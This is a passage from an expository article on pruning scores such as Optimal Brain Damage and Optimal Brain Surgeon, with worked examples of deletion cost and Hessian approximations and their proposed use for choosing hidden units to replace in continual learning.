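# Pruning scores such as Optimal Brain Damage and their use for choosing which hidden units to replace

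## Pruning, replacement and the cost of deleting a connection

A pruning score estimates how much worse a neural network would perform without one of its connections or units. Engineers use these scores to shrink trained networks by deleting the lowest-ranked parts. The best-known score comes from *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989). Researchers on continual learning, in which a network learns from an endless stream of changing data, have since suggested another use for such scores. A network that trains for long on changing data tends to get worse at learning, and one remedy is to give a few of its units new random values from time to time. Ranking units by importance is an obvious way to choose which ones to replace, although *Optimal Brain Damage* derived its score for networks that had finished training.

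### Units, weights and training

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a prediction through many small calculations, each done by a unit. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A hidden unit computes one number and sends it along its connections to other units. Every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) calls the receiving unit a consumer. The consumer adds up the weighted numbers that arrive, usually adds a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this last step with the function ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A linear unit outputs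 the total without applying a function.

Before training, the network's weights are small random numbers and its predictions are useless. Training improves them by reducing the loss, a single number that measures the network's error. For a network that predicts a quantity, a common choice is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between prediction and target, averaged over the examples. Many authors halve it to simplify the derivatives, which doesn't change which weights minimize it.

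Write $L$ for the loss and $w_i$ for one weight. The derivative $\partial L/\partial w_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as $w_i$ increases slightly and all the other weights stay put. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per weight. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its derivative,

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\alpha$, the step size, is a small positive number. It then does the same with the next example or batch of examples. Where the gradient is zero, nothing moves.

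Computing the loss on an example takes one forward pass through the network. Backpropagation then computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in a single backward pass, which takes little computation even in a network with millions of weights. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents backpropagation as a rule for passing errors back one layer at a time: the error at a unit is a weighted sum of the errors in the next layer, multiplied by the slope of the unit's own function. However, a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in a weight, and deleting a connection is usually a larger change.

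### Deleting for good and starting afresh

Pruning begins with a network that has already learned its task. Le Cun and colleagues define deleting a parameter as setting it to 0 and freezing it there. To delete a unit is to cut all of its connections. The motives differ. Le Cun and colleagues worried that a network with too many weights for its training data would generalize badly, so that a smaller one might do better on new cases. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, wanted to save computation, energy and memory. Retraining often follows, to repair the damage, but Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed their method to do without it, because few people can afford to retrain a model with billions of weights. The usual outcome is a network with fewer working parts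 and nothing in the place of those that went. (Le Cun and colleagues do mention a variant in which deleted weights may adapt again. That is as near as their paper comes to replacement.)

Replacement addresses a different problem. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) use "loss of plasticity" to mean a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training on changing data. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, which concerns old examples. For a robot that has to find its way around a house whose layout changes, loss of plasticity would make a new layout hard to learn, however well the robot remembered the old one, whereas forgetting would leave it lost when the furniture was moved back.

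One can test for plasticity loss by giving a network the same new task and training budget at different points in its training and checking whether it improves less later on. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran such a test on language models of up to 314 million parameters and found plasticity loss in all of them, though it began later in the larger ones. The loss seems milder when the data shift gradually, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026). Researchers have not agreed on a cause.

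The case for fresh random values rests on an observation by Dohare and colleagues in their 2023 paper. When a network meets its thousandth task, the learning algorithm is the same as it was for the first, and only the weights differ. They were small and random at the start, and training has since changed them. Something about the random start must have helped learning, and training must have removed it. One symptom is dormant units, which output zero, or nearly zero, on almost all inputs. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every example, the derivatives for its incoming weights are typically zero too, so gradient descent cannot revive it, but new random weights can.

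Replacement reinitializes a few little-used units, typically fewer than one per update, while the network goes on learning, and the network stays the same size. In the 2024 version, Dohare and colleagues set each new unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the unit has no effect on the units it feeds until training changes those weights. Replacing a unit therefore does the same immediate damage as pruning it.

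In 2023, Dohare and colleagues conceded that their way of choosing which units to replace was heuristic. They called adapting pruning measures such as Optimal Brain Damage a promising direction and left it to future work.

### Deletion cost

Both tasks need a standard against which to judge a score. The deletion cost of a weight is the exact change in the loss when that weight goes to zero and nothing else changes:

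$$C_i = L(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},\,0,\,w_{i+1},\dots,w_N)\;-\;L(w_1,\dots,w_N),$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, call this quantity the true utility of the weight and define it on a single example; for pruning, the loss is normally an average over the training set. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, had used the same difference for whole units: the error without the unit minus the error with it.

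The definition assumes that nothing else changes, so the other weights keep their values and the network is not retrained. It also includes only the present loss. Elsayed and Mahmood say that future losses should ideally count too, but that a learner can assess only the present one. Leaving out future losses hardly matters for a finished network on fixed data, but it is a limitation when choosing units to replace, because the purpose of replacement is to gain a new unit that may learn something useful later.

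The deletion cost is positive when the network does worse without the weight and negative when it does better. Molchanov and colleagues point out that real networks contain units whose removal lowers the loss, because training works from samples of the data and need not end at a true minimum. They rank units by the square of the change in loss, so a unit that does harm gets the same importance as one that does an equal amount of good.

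Measuring directly how much each deletion raises the loss is simple but slow. The procedure runs the data through the intact network once and records the loss. Then, for each weight in turn, it sets the weight to zero, runs the data through again, records the new loss, and restores the weight. For $N$ weights, this takes $N+1$ passes through the data. Le Cun and colleagues judged this prohibitively laborious for a network that was small by later standards. It had 2,578 free parameters and was trained on about 9,300 examples, so a single ranking would have taken some 24 million forward passes of one example each. Their pruning method also calls for a new ranking after every round of deletion and retraining. By comparison, the language models in the main experiments of Sun and colleagues have between seven billion and 70 billion weights.

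Ranking units takes fewer passes than ranking weights, because a network has far fewer units, but replacement cancels this saving. A pruner can rank the units once and then not again for a while, but a network that may replace a unit at any update needs a ranking that is always current. In one experiment by Dohare and colleagues, a network with 6,000 hidden units learned from 48 million images, one at a time. Measuring how much deleting each unit would change the error on every image would have taken 288 billion extra forward passes. Mozer and Smolensky noticed at the outset that the measurement is even harder when the training set changes, as it always does in continual learning.

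Deletion cost also measures the effect of removing one part at a time, while pruning usually removes many. How much this matters depends on the network. Molchanov and colleagues tested it in the first layer of a small image classifier, where 16 units are few enough to try every combination. When they removed only a few units, the best possible set was not significantly better than the set they found by repeatedly removing the single best candidate. This gives some support for estimating the effect of each deletion separately, though the result comes from one layer of one small network.

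*A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) lists the change in loss when a weight is removed among the widely used measures of importance, and notes that researchers usually approximate this change from derivatives.

### A running example

A network small enough to work out by hand will serve to test these estimates. Three hidden units feed one linear output unit, which has no bias. Call the hidden units' outputs $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The outgoing weights are 1, 1.2 and 3, so the prediction is

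$$\hat y = 1\cdot h_1 + 1.2\cdot h_2 + 3\cdot h_3.$$

Units 1 and 2 each output +1 or −1, with mean zero. Their correlation is 0.9, so they agree on 95% of examples. Unit 3 outputs +0.2 or −0.2, also with mean zero, independently of the other two. A training set of 80 examples can match these statistics exactly. Units 1 and 2 agree in four of the eight possible output patterns, and each of those appears 19 times. The other four patterns appear once each.

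The loss is half the mean squared error, and the network's output $\hat y$ equals the target $y$ on every example. The loss and its gradient are therefore both zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

Now delete the connection from unit 1. The prediction loses the term $1\cdot h_1$, which is +1 or −1, so it is off by 1 on every example. The squared error is 1 throughout, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.5. In general, deleting weight $i$ from this network leaves an error of size $|w_i h_i|$ on each example, and

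$$C_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_i^2\,\overline{h_i^2},$$

where the bar stands for the average over examples. That average is 1 for units 1 and 2, and 0.04 for unit 3.

| Hidden unit | Output | Outgoing weight | Error after deletion | Deletion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | ±1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | ±0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

Deleting the largest weight, 3, has the smallest effect because that weight multiplies such a small number. Pruning the smallest weight first would remove the connection from unit 1, with an effect of 0.5, when deleting the largest weight would have an effect of only 0.18. Sun and colleagues motivate their own score with a similar case, a unit with two inputs of very different size. If the input on the smaller weight is large enough, the larger weight should be removed.

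Each hidden unit here has a single outgoing connection, so the cost of deleting the connection is also the cost of deleting the unit. This does not hold in larger networks. The correlation between units 1 and 2 does not affect the three costs, because each deletion leaves the other two weights unchanged. It matters when two weights are deleted together, or when the remaining weights can adjust after one is deleted.

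## Optimal Brain Damage

Optimal Brain Damage predicts how much deleting each weight would increase a network's error, without deleting any of them. This avoids the millions of forward passes that direct measurement would take. Le Cun and colleagues tried it on a network that recognized handwritten digits.

A simple approach is to delete the smallest weights first. Le Cun and colleagues considered this a reasonable start, but they wanted a score with a theoretical basis, and the running example has already shown that size can be misleading. They called their score the saliency and defined it as the change in training error caused by deleting a weight. Their method only estimates this change, and "saliency" now usually means the estimate.

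### A local model of the loss

Take one weight, $u$, and hold all the others fixed. The loss is then a curve over $u$. Close to the weight's present value, two numbers describe the curve well: its slope $g$, which backpropagation supplies, and its curvature $h$, the second derivative, which is the rate at which the slope changes as $u$ changes. If $u$ moves by $\delta$, the Taylor expansion of the loss gives

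$$\delta L = g\,\delta + \tfrac12 h\,\delta^2 + \text{terms in } \delta^3 \text{ and higher powers}.$$

When $\delta$ is small, its cube is much smaller than its square, so the leftover terms hardly matter. Deleting the weight moves it from $u$ to 0, so $\delta = -u$.

Le Cun and colleagues write the same expansion for all parameters at once. (They speak of parameters because in their network a single parameter can set the weight of many connections. Until that matters, a parameter is just a weight.) If each parameter $u_i$ moves by $\delta u_i$, then

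$$\delta L = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j \;+\; O(\|\delta u\|^3),$$

where

$$g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}, \qquad h_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial u_i\,\partial u_j}.$$

The Hessian is the matrix of all the $h_{ij}$. A diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss along one parameter. An off-diagonal entry $h_{ij}$ measures how much changing one parameter alters the slope along another. The last term contains everything of third order and above. Second derivatives have two subscripts here, while the single-subscript $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ in the running example are still the outputs of hidden units.

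The equation is of little practical use as it stands because the Hessian for 2,578 parameters has more than six and a half million entries, and Le Cun and colleagues considered it very difficult to compute. They therefore keep only the second sum, which contains the diagonal entries, and make an assumption to justify dropping each of the other terms.

The diagonal approximation removes the sum over pairs. It assumes that deleting several parameters together raises the loss by the sum of the increases that each deletion would cause alone. For a single deletion the approximation is exact, because only one $\delta u_i$ is nonzero and every product of two different ones vanishes. The assumption matters when saliencies are added to predict the effect of several deletions.

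Le Cun and colleagues eliminate the slopes by assuming that training has converged, so that the parameters sit at a local minimum of the loss and every $g_i$ is zero. This assumption, called the extremal approximation, fails in a network that is still learning. It also means that no $h_{ii}$ can be negative, so the method cannot predict when deleting a parameter would lower the loss, as sometimes happens in real networks.

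The quadratic approximation neglects the remaining terms, which are of third order and higher. It therefore assumes that the curvature at the weight's present value stays the same all the way to zero. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning methods, states the condition as a small change to the weights and a Hessian that is constant along the direction of the change. But deleting a weight always moves it all the way to zero, so the larger the weight, the greater the distance over which the assumption must hold.

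With $\delta u_k = -u_k$, what remains for parameter $k$ is its saliency:

$$s_k = \tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2.$$

The factor $u_k^2$ is the squared distance the parameter moves when it is deleted, and the curvature $h_{kk}$ measures how sharply the loss rises as it moves. If all parameters had the same curvature, ranking them by saliency would give the same order as ranking them by size. Deleting the smallest weights first therefore makes sense to the extent that curvatures are similar. Where they differ, deleting a large weight with low curvature may raise the loss less than deleting a small weight with high curvature.

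### Where the formula is exact and where it fails

In the running example the formula gives the deletion costs exactly. Fix the second and third outgoing weights and let the first, $w_1$, vary. The prediction is then off by $(w_1 - 1)h_1$. Since $h_1^2$ is 1 on every example, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12 (w_1 - 1)^2,$$

a parabola with curvature 1 whose lowest point is at the present weight. The same reasoning gives $\tfrac12(w_2 - 1.2)^2$ for the second weight and $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.04\,(w_3 - 3)^2$ for the third. Each curvature is the average squared output of the hidden unit concerned.

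| Hidden unit | Curvature $h_{kk}$ | Outgoing weight | Saliency | Deletion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The agreement is perfect because the example meets every condition of the derivation. The prediction is linear in the three weights, so the squared error is quadratic in them and the expansion has no terms above second order. Training has reached the minimum, so the slopes are zero. Each row of the table describes the deletion of a single weight, so there are no interactions between deleted weights to neglect.

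Most networks break at least one of these conditions. The digit reader, for example, passed each unit's total through a squashing function, which flattens out when the total is large. A common one is tanh, whose output stays between −1 and +1. Suppose an output unit has one incoming weight $w$ and an input that is always 1, so its output is $\tanh w$. Suppose also that training has brought this output exactly to its target, and that the loss is half the squared error. The curvature at the minimum is then the square of the slope of tanh at $w$. The table compares two such units, with weights of 0.5 and 2.

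| Weight | Output | Slope of tanh | Saliency | Deletion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.786 | 0.077 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.465 |

The saliency is somewhat too low for the smaller weight and too low by a factor of about 46 for the larger one. This reverses their order, so pruning by saliency would delete the weight of 2 first and do more than four times as much damage as deleting the other. The unit with the larger weight operates on the flat part of its function, where a small change in the weight barely alters the output, so the curvature at the minimum is close to zero. Setting the weight to zero crosses the steep part of the function, which the curvature at the minimum does not reflect.

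### Second derivatives for about the price of a gradient

The formula needs one second derivative per parameter. In his 1987 thesis, Le Cun had worked out an efficient way to compute these derivatives that closely resembles backpropagation.

Write $w_{ij}$ for the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, $x_j$ for the number that unit $j$ sends, $a_i$ for the total that the consumer $i$ adds up, and $f$ for the function it then applies:

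$$a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad x_i = f(a_i).$$

Raising $w_{ij}$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises the consumer's total by $\varepsilon x_j$. This is the only way in which the weight influences the loss, and $x_j$ itself does not depend on $w_{ij}$. Each differentiation with respect to the weight is therefore a differentiation with respect to the total, multiplied by $x_j$. Doing it once gives the ordinary gradient, and doing it twice gives

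$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_{ij}^2} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i^2}\,x_j^2.$$

So the second derivative of a weight is the consumer's curvature times the squared input. All the connections into a consumer share its curvature, and the forward pass has already computed the inputs. These expressions hold for a single example, and Le Cun and colleagues average them over the training set. In the running example, the consumer is a linear output unit with a curvature of 1 on every training example, so the second derivatives are the averages of the squared inputs, which are 1, 1 and 0.04, as before.

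It remains to find the curvature at each unit's total. At the output the loss gives it directly. If the loss on one example is the squared difference between an output $x_i$ and its target $d_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i^2} = 2f'(a_i)^2 - 2(d_i - x_i)\,f''(a_i),$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the unit's function and $f''$ its curvature. For a hidden unit, the procedure works backwards from the units $l$ that consume its output:

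$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i^2} \approx f'(a_i)^2 \sum_l w_{li}^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_l^2} \;+\; f''(a_i)\sum_l w_{li}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_l}.$$

The first term has the same form as ordinary backpropagation, but with the weights and the slope squared. The second term accounts for the bend in the unit's own function, and it needs only first derivatives of the error, which ordinary backpropagation already computes. In the running example, the second term is zero because the error is zero. If units 1 and 3 both operate where their functions have slope 1, the second derivative of the error with respect to unit 1's total is $1^2 \cdot 1 = 1$, and with respect to unit 3's total it is $3^2 \cdot 1 = 9$. The second derivative for a connection into unit 3 is therefore nine times that for a connection into unit 1 that carries the same input.

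One such sweep through the layers takes about as much computation as finding the gradient. In *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues (2024) timed a refined version inside a training algorithm. An update with second derivatives took about twice as long as one with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that needs only first derivatives.

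### What the cheap computation leaves out

The backward rule is approximate because it ignores interactions between units. A change in one hidden unit alters several consumers' totals together, and the loss may depend on their combination. The first sum in the exact rule, as Elsayed and colleagues write it, therefore runs over all pairs of consumers. With 128 consumers, the approximation keeps 128 terms of that sum and ignores 16,256. So adding up the saliencies of several weights assumes that parts do not interact, and computing the saliency of a single weight also assumes this, though less visibly.

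With squared error, the omission does no harm in the last layer, because each output unit's total affects only its own error. It also does no harm in a network with one hidden layer. Errors can first arise one layer further back. Elsayed and colleagues measured how much the omission could matter in a network with four hidden layers of 128 units, trained to recognize handwritten characters. For each layer, they took the table of second derivatives with respect to the units' totals and divided the size of its diagonal by the size of the whole table, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared entries. A purely diagonal table scores 1, and a random table of these dimensions scores about 0.09. The four layers scored between 0.89 and 0.94 before training, and 0.75, 0.54, 0.81 and 0.98 after it.

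In the second layer, a ratio of 0.54 means that the diagonal accounts for only about 29% of the sum of squares, and the rest lies in the entries that the backward rule drops. Elsayed and colleagues' conclusion that the diagonal dominates both before and after training therefore seems too strong. Training also moved three of the four layers away from the diagonal form, and pruning usually takes place after training. Still, on a smaller network, Elsayed and colleagues' version of the rule came closer to the exact second derivatives than any alternative they tried, including estimates that average 50 random samples.

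Shared parameters need one more step. The digit reader scanned its input image with small detectors, and every copy of a detector used the same weights at a different position. If $V_k$ is the set of connections that parameter $u_k$ controls, Le Cun and colleagues add up their second derivatives:

$$h_{kk} = \sum_{(i,j)\in V_k} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_{ij}^2}.$$

The network's first layer had four such detectors, each with 26 parameters and 576 copies, so 104 parameters controlled about 60,000 of the network's 98,442 connections. For these parameters, the sum is again an approximation, though Le Cun and colleagues present it as a plain application of the chain rule. Changing a shared parameter changes all 576 of its connections together, so the exact second derivative would also include the interaction between each pair of them.

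An estimate of $h_{kk}$ can also be negative. The exact value cannot be negative at a true minimum, but training usually stops a little short of the minimum, and the backward rule is inexact. The negative values come from the term with $f''$. For example, if a tanh output unit gives 0.9 when its target is −1, the formula for the output layer yields a curvature of about −1.23. If many examples behaved like this, the saliencies of the unit's incoming weights would be negative, and the largest of those weights could be deleted first.

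Le Cun and colleagues mention a remedy, the Levenberg-Marquardt approximation, which leaves out the terms with $f''$ both at the output and in the backward rule. Only squares and sums of squares remain, so no estimate can be negative. In the case just described, the curvature becomes 0.07. For units with ReLU functions, the simplification changes nothing in the hidden layers, because a function made of straight pieces has no curvature except at the kink. The simplified rule also takes less computation. Elsayed and colleagues found that an update with it took only 1.25 times as long as one with Adam. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) write in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* that users of Optimal Brain Damage in practice compute this simplified curvature (the generalized Gauss-Newton approximation), even though the 1989 formulas contain the Hessian.

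The diagonal of the Hessian takes little computation in principle, but *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) notes that many deep learning frameworks offered no straightforward way to compute it efficiently. Its implementation of Optimal Brain Damage instead estimated the diagonal from random vectors, with ten draws on each of 1,000 small batches of data. The estimates were close to the true values but took too much computation to repeat in full at every round of pruning.

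### The recipe

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a reasonable network architecture.
2. Train the network until it reaches a reasonable solution.
3. Compute the second derivative $h_{kk}$ for each parameter.
4. Compute each saliency, $s_k = h_{kk}u_k^2/2$.
5. Sort the parameters by saliency and delete some of those at the bottom.
6. Go back to step 2.

Returning to step 2 repairs the network and also prepares it for the next ranking. The formula assumes that the parameters are at a minimum, and each round of deletions moves them away from it, so the network has to be retrained before the parameters are ranked again. Le Cun and colleagues don't say how many parameters to delete in a round or when to stop. They do suggest a variant that shrinks the low-saliency parameters instead of setting them to zero at once. This would suit the quadratic approximation better, since a smaller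 step stays closer to the point where the curvature was measured.

### Pruning the digit reader

The network took an image of 16 by 16 pixels and had ten output units, one per digit. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues report in the companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, that they had already used Optimal Brain Damage to derive its architecture from an earlier one with four times as many parameters. For the pruning experiments, Le Cun and colleagues report about 9,300 training examples and 3,350 test examples. These are almost exactly the numbers of handwritten and printed digits in the companion paper, which mixes the two kinds and divides them into 9,840 for training and 2,707 for testing. The split may have changed between the papers, or one of them may mislabel it.

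Le Cun and colleagues first compared deleting parameters in order of saliency, in order of size, and at random. Deleting by saliency raised the training loss significantly less than deleting by size. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot.

In a second comparison, Optimal Brain Damage tested the formula itself by adding up the saliencies of the deleted parameters and comparing this prediction with the actual loss of the pruned network. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters, after which the actual loss rose above the prediction. The agreement was judged by eye from curves on a decibel scale, where a gap of one decibel is a difference of 26%.

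They then retrained the network. With up to 1,500 parameters deleted, or about 60%, it did almost as well as the original on both the training and the test examples. The formula stops predicting the immediate damage at 30%, but retraining let the remaining 1,078 parameters largely make up for deletions beyond that point.

It is harder to tell how much of that recovery came from choosing the right parameters, because Le Cun and colleagues show the effect of retraining only for deletion by saliency. Later work gives some reason to suspect that a network pruned by weight size would have recovered just as well. Laurent and colleagues pruned three image classifiers with several scores and then retrained each pruned network. Scores based on a model of the loss kept the loss lower than weight size did immediately after pruning, but this advantage did not necessarily last through retraining.

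The structure of the digit-reading network also favored the method. Its last layer connected 192 hidden units to the ten outputs, which with the biases makes 1,930 parameters, three-quarters of the total. No two connections in that layer share a parameter, and the curvature at the output units is computed directly from the loss, without a backward rule. Most of the second derivatives were therefore free of the interaction errors that can build up in earlier layers. Deleting 1,500 parameters from this network means taking at least 852 from the last layer, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how the method performs deep inside a network.

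Le Cun and colleagues also used saliencies to choose by hand what to remove. They plotted the saliencies of all 10,000 parameters in the earlier, larger network and were surprised to find that several large groups were expendable. They therefore removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The mean squared error increased tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new examples, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before.

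This last result counts against judging parameters by how much deleting them raises the training loss, however well saliency estimates that rise. The layer was very valuable by the training loss, but the network did better without it on the measure that mattered to the post office. Le Cun and colleagues concluded that mean squared error was not the best loss for the task. The episode also shows saliency being applied to groups of parameters, though informally, by a person reading the chart. *S$^3$* (2026) turns the idea into a formula for pruning in blocks, which sums $\tfrac12 h_{kk}u_k^2$ over the weights in each block and keeps the blocks with the largest totals.

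Pruning by hand with the help of the charts reduced the number of parameters by a factor of four, and automatic deletion reduced it by a further factor of more than two. The final network was considerably faster and slightly more accurate.

### Why the prediction fails after 800 deletions

Le Cun and colleagues offer two explanations for the growing gap between predicted and actual loss. One is that the neglected off-diagonal terms become disproportionately important as deletions accumulate. This is plausible because the number of these terms grows with the square of the number of deletions, although many must be tiny and positive and negative ones partly cancel. For 800 deleted parameters, the prediction sums 800 saliencies and omits terms for 319,600 distinct pairs. For 1,500 deletions, it omits terms for more than 1.1 million pairs.

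The other explanation is the size of the weights. Saliency includes the squared weight, so the parameters at the bottom of the list tend to be small, and pruning reaches the larger ones later. Doubling a parameter makes the quadratic term four times as large at the same curvature, but it makes the neglected cubic term eight times as large. The tanh unit with a weight of 2 is an extreme case of this effect. Le Cun and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributed.

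Both causes suggest deleting fewer parameters at a time and recomputing the saliencies after each deletion. Laurent and colleagues tested this on networks with up to several million parameters. They removed a fixed share of the parameters in 1 to 140 steps, recomputing the scores at each step and not retraining until the end. Using more steps drastically reduced the damage to the loss. When they used Optimal Brain Damage in a single step, without a penalty for deleting large weights, the runs diverged for all five random seeds. However, smaller steps still leave the off-diagonal terms out of the score. Hassibi and Stork (1992) included these terms in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

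## Optimal Brain Surgeon and the interactions between weights

In the running example, the saliencies of the connections from units 1 and 2 add up to 1.22, but deleting both connections raises the loss by 2.3. On the 95% of examples where the two units agree, the prediction loses 1 and 1.2 in the same direction, so it is off by 2.2, and the square of 2.2 is about twice the sum of the squares of 1 and 1.2. Averaged over all examples, the loss becomes

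$$\tfrac12\,\overline{(h_1+1.2\,h_2)^2} \;=\; \tfrac12\cdot 1 \;+\; \tfrac12\cdot 1.44 \;+\; 0.9\cdot 1\cdot 1.2 \;=\; 2.3.$$

The first two terms are the saliencies. The third, 1.08, is the product of the two weights and the Hessian's off-diagonal entry for the pair. That entry, 0.9, is the average product of the two units' outputs. The diagonal approximation sets it to zero.

Adding the separate scores can also overestimate the effect of deleting both units. If the second weight were −1.2, the two units would nearly cancel each other, and deleting both would raise the loss by only 0.14, less than deleting either one alone. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which uses pruning to analyse language models, warns that weights with small scores may have a large joint effect and that weights with large scores may be partly redundant.

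Interactions matter even for a single deletion if the other weights can change afterwards. Since unit 2 nearly duplicates unit 1, a larger weight on unit 2 could make up for most of what the network loses when unit 1 is deleted. Hassibi and Stork built this adjustment into their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon.

### Deleting one weight and adjusting the rest

The derivation starts where Optimal Brain Damage does, with a network at a local minimum of the loss and an expansion that stops at second order. It keeps the whole Hessian $H$, however, and lets every weight move. Write $\delta w$ for the list of changes to all the weights. The predicted increase in the loss is

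$$\delta L = \tfrac12\,\delta w^{T} H\,\delta w .$$

Deleting weight $q$ fixes its change at $\delta w_q = -w_q$. This condition can be written as $e_q^{T}\delta w + w_q = 0$, where $e_q$ is the vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The changes to the other weights can then be chosen so that the loss rises as little as possible.

The standard tool for minimizing under a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown $\lambda$ that multiplies the condition:

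$$\tfrac12\,\delta w^{T} H\,\delta w + \lambda\,(e_q^{T}\delta w + w_q).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta w$ to zero gives $H\,\delta w = -\lambda e_q$, so $\delta w = -\lambda H^{-1}e_q$, where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian. Putting this into the condition gives $\lambda = w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. The best changes and the resulting cost are therefore

$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}} .$$

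Hassibi and Stork also call $L_q$ the saliency. When $H$ is diagonal, $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is $1/h_{qq}$ and the formula reduces to the saliency of Optimal Brain Damage.

In the running example, the Hessian and its inverse are

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0\\0.9&1&0\\0&0&0.04\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.26&-4.74&0\\-4.74&5.26&0\\0&0&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two methods then give these results:

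| Deleted connection | Saliency, Optimal Brain Damage | Saliency, Optimal Brain Surgeon | Adjustment of the other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 | weight 2 rises from 1.2 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.137 | weight 1 rises from 1 to 2.08 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | none |

Deleting connection 3 was predicted to increase the error least and is now predicted to increase it most, because the predicted increases for the other two connections have fallen by 81%. The prediction for connection 3 has not changed, because no other unit's output is correlated with unit 3's, so the remaining connections cannot compensate for its removal.

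The first row is easy to check. With connection 1 removed and weight 2 at 2.1, the prediction is off by 0.1 on the 95% of examples where the units agree and by 1.9 on the other 5%. The average squared error is 0.19, and half of that is 0.095. The quantity $1/[H^{-1}]_{11}$ is also 0.19. For a linear consumer, it is the part of unit 1's average squared output that no weighted sum of the other units can reproduce. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026), which applies the formula to networks with feedback connections, describes the adjustment as moving the lost input onto correlated inputs that remain.

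### Before and after the adjustment

Both saliencies for connection 1 are correct, because they estimate different quantities. Optimal Brain Damage estimates the loss immediately after the deletion, with all the other weights unchanged. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates the loss after the other weights have been adjusted to minimize it. If both methods use the same Hessian, the Optimal Brain Surgeon estimate can't be larger, because leaving the other weights unchanged is one of the possible adjustments.

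Deleting connection 1 causes the smaller increase in error only if weight 2 is adjusted. If weight 2 stays at 1.2, the deletion still increases the error by 0.5, so in this example Optimal Brain Damage, not Optimal Brain Surgeon, correctly ranks the connections by how much deleting each one increases the error.

Retraining can make the adjustment instead of the formula. If connection 1 is deleted, gradient descent on the remaining weights will gradually move weight 2 to 2.1, because that is the new minimum. But retraining cannot undo a poor choice of what to delete. A pruner who followed Optimal Brain Damage would remove connection 3 and remain at a loss of 0.18 however long the retraining lasted. (If two connections had to go, both methods would end up with the same network, in which only unit 2 is connected, with a weight of 2.1.)

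Optimal Brain Surgeon's saliencies are even less suitable for adding up than those of Optimal Brain Damage. For connections 1 and 2 they sum to 0.23, a tenth of the increase in error from deleting both. Deleting either connection adds little error only if the other stays. Once connection 1 is gone, weight 2 has grown to 2.1 and no other weight can compensate for its removal, so the increase in error from deleting it jumps from 0.137 to 2.205. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* notes in a footnote that removing the lowest-ranked weight may make the next one much more important. The two steps together increase the error by 0.095 + 2.205 = 2.3, exactly as much as the joint deletion, so the method handles several deletions correctly if it recomputes everything after each one.

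There is also a formula for removing a whole set of weights at once. Ilin and Richtarik (2025), in *Thanos*, derive it by imposing one condition per deleted weight. If $w_Q$ lists the deleted weights and $[H^{-1}]_{QQ}$ is the part of the inverse that concerns them, the cost simplifies to

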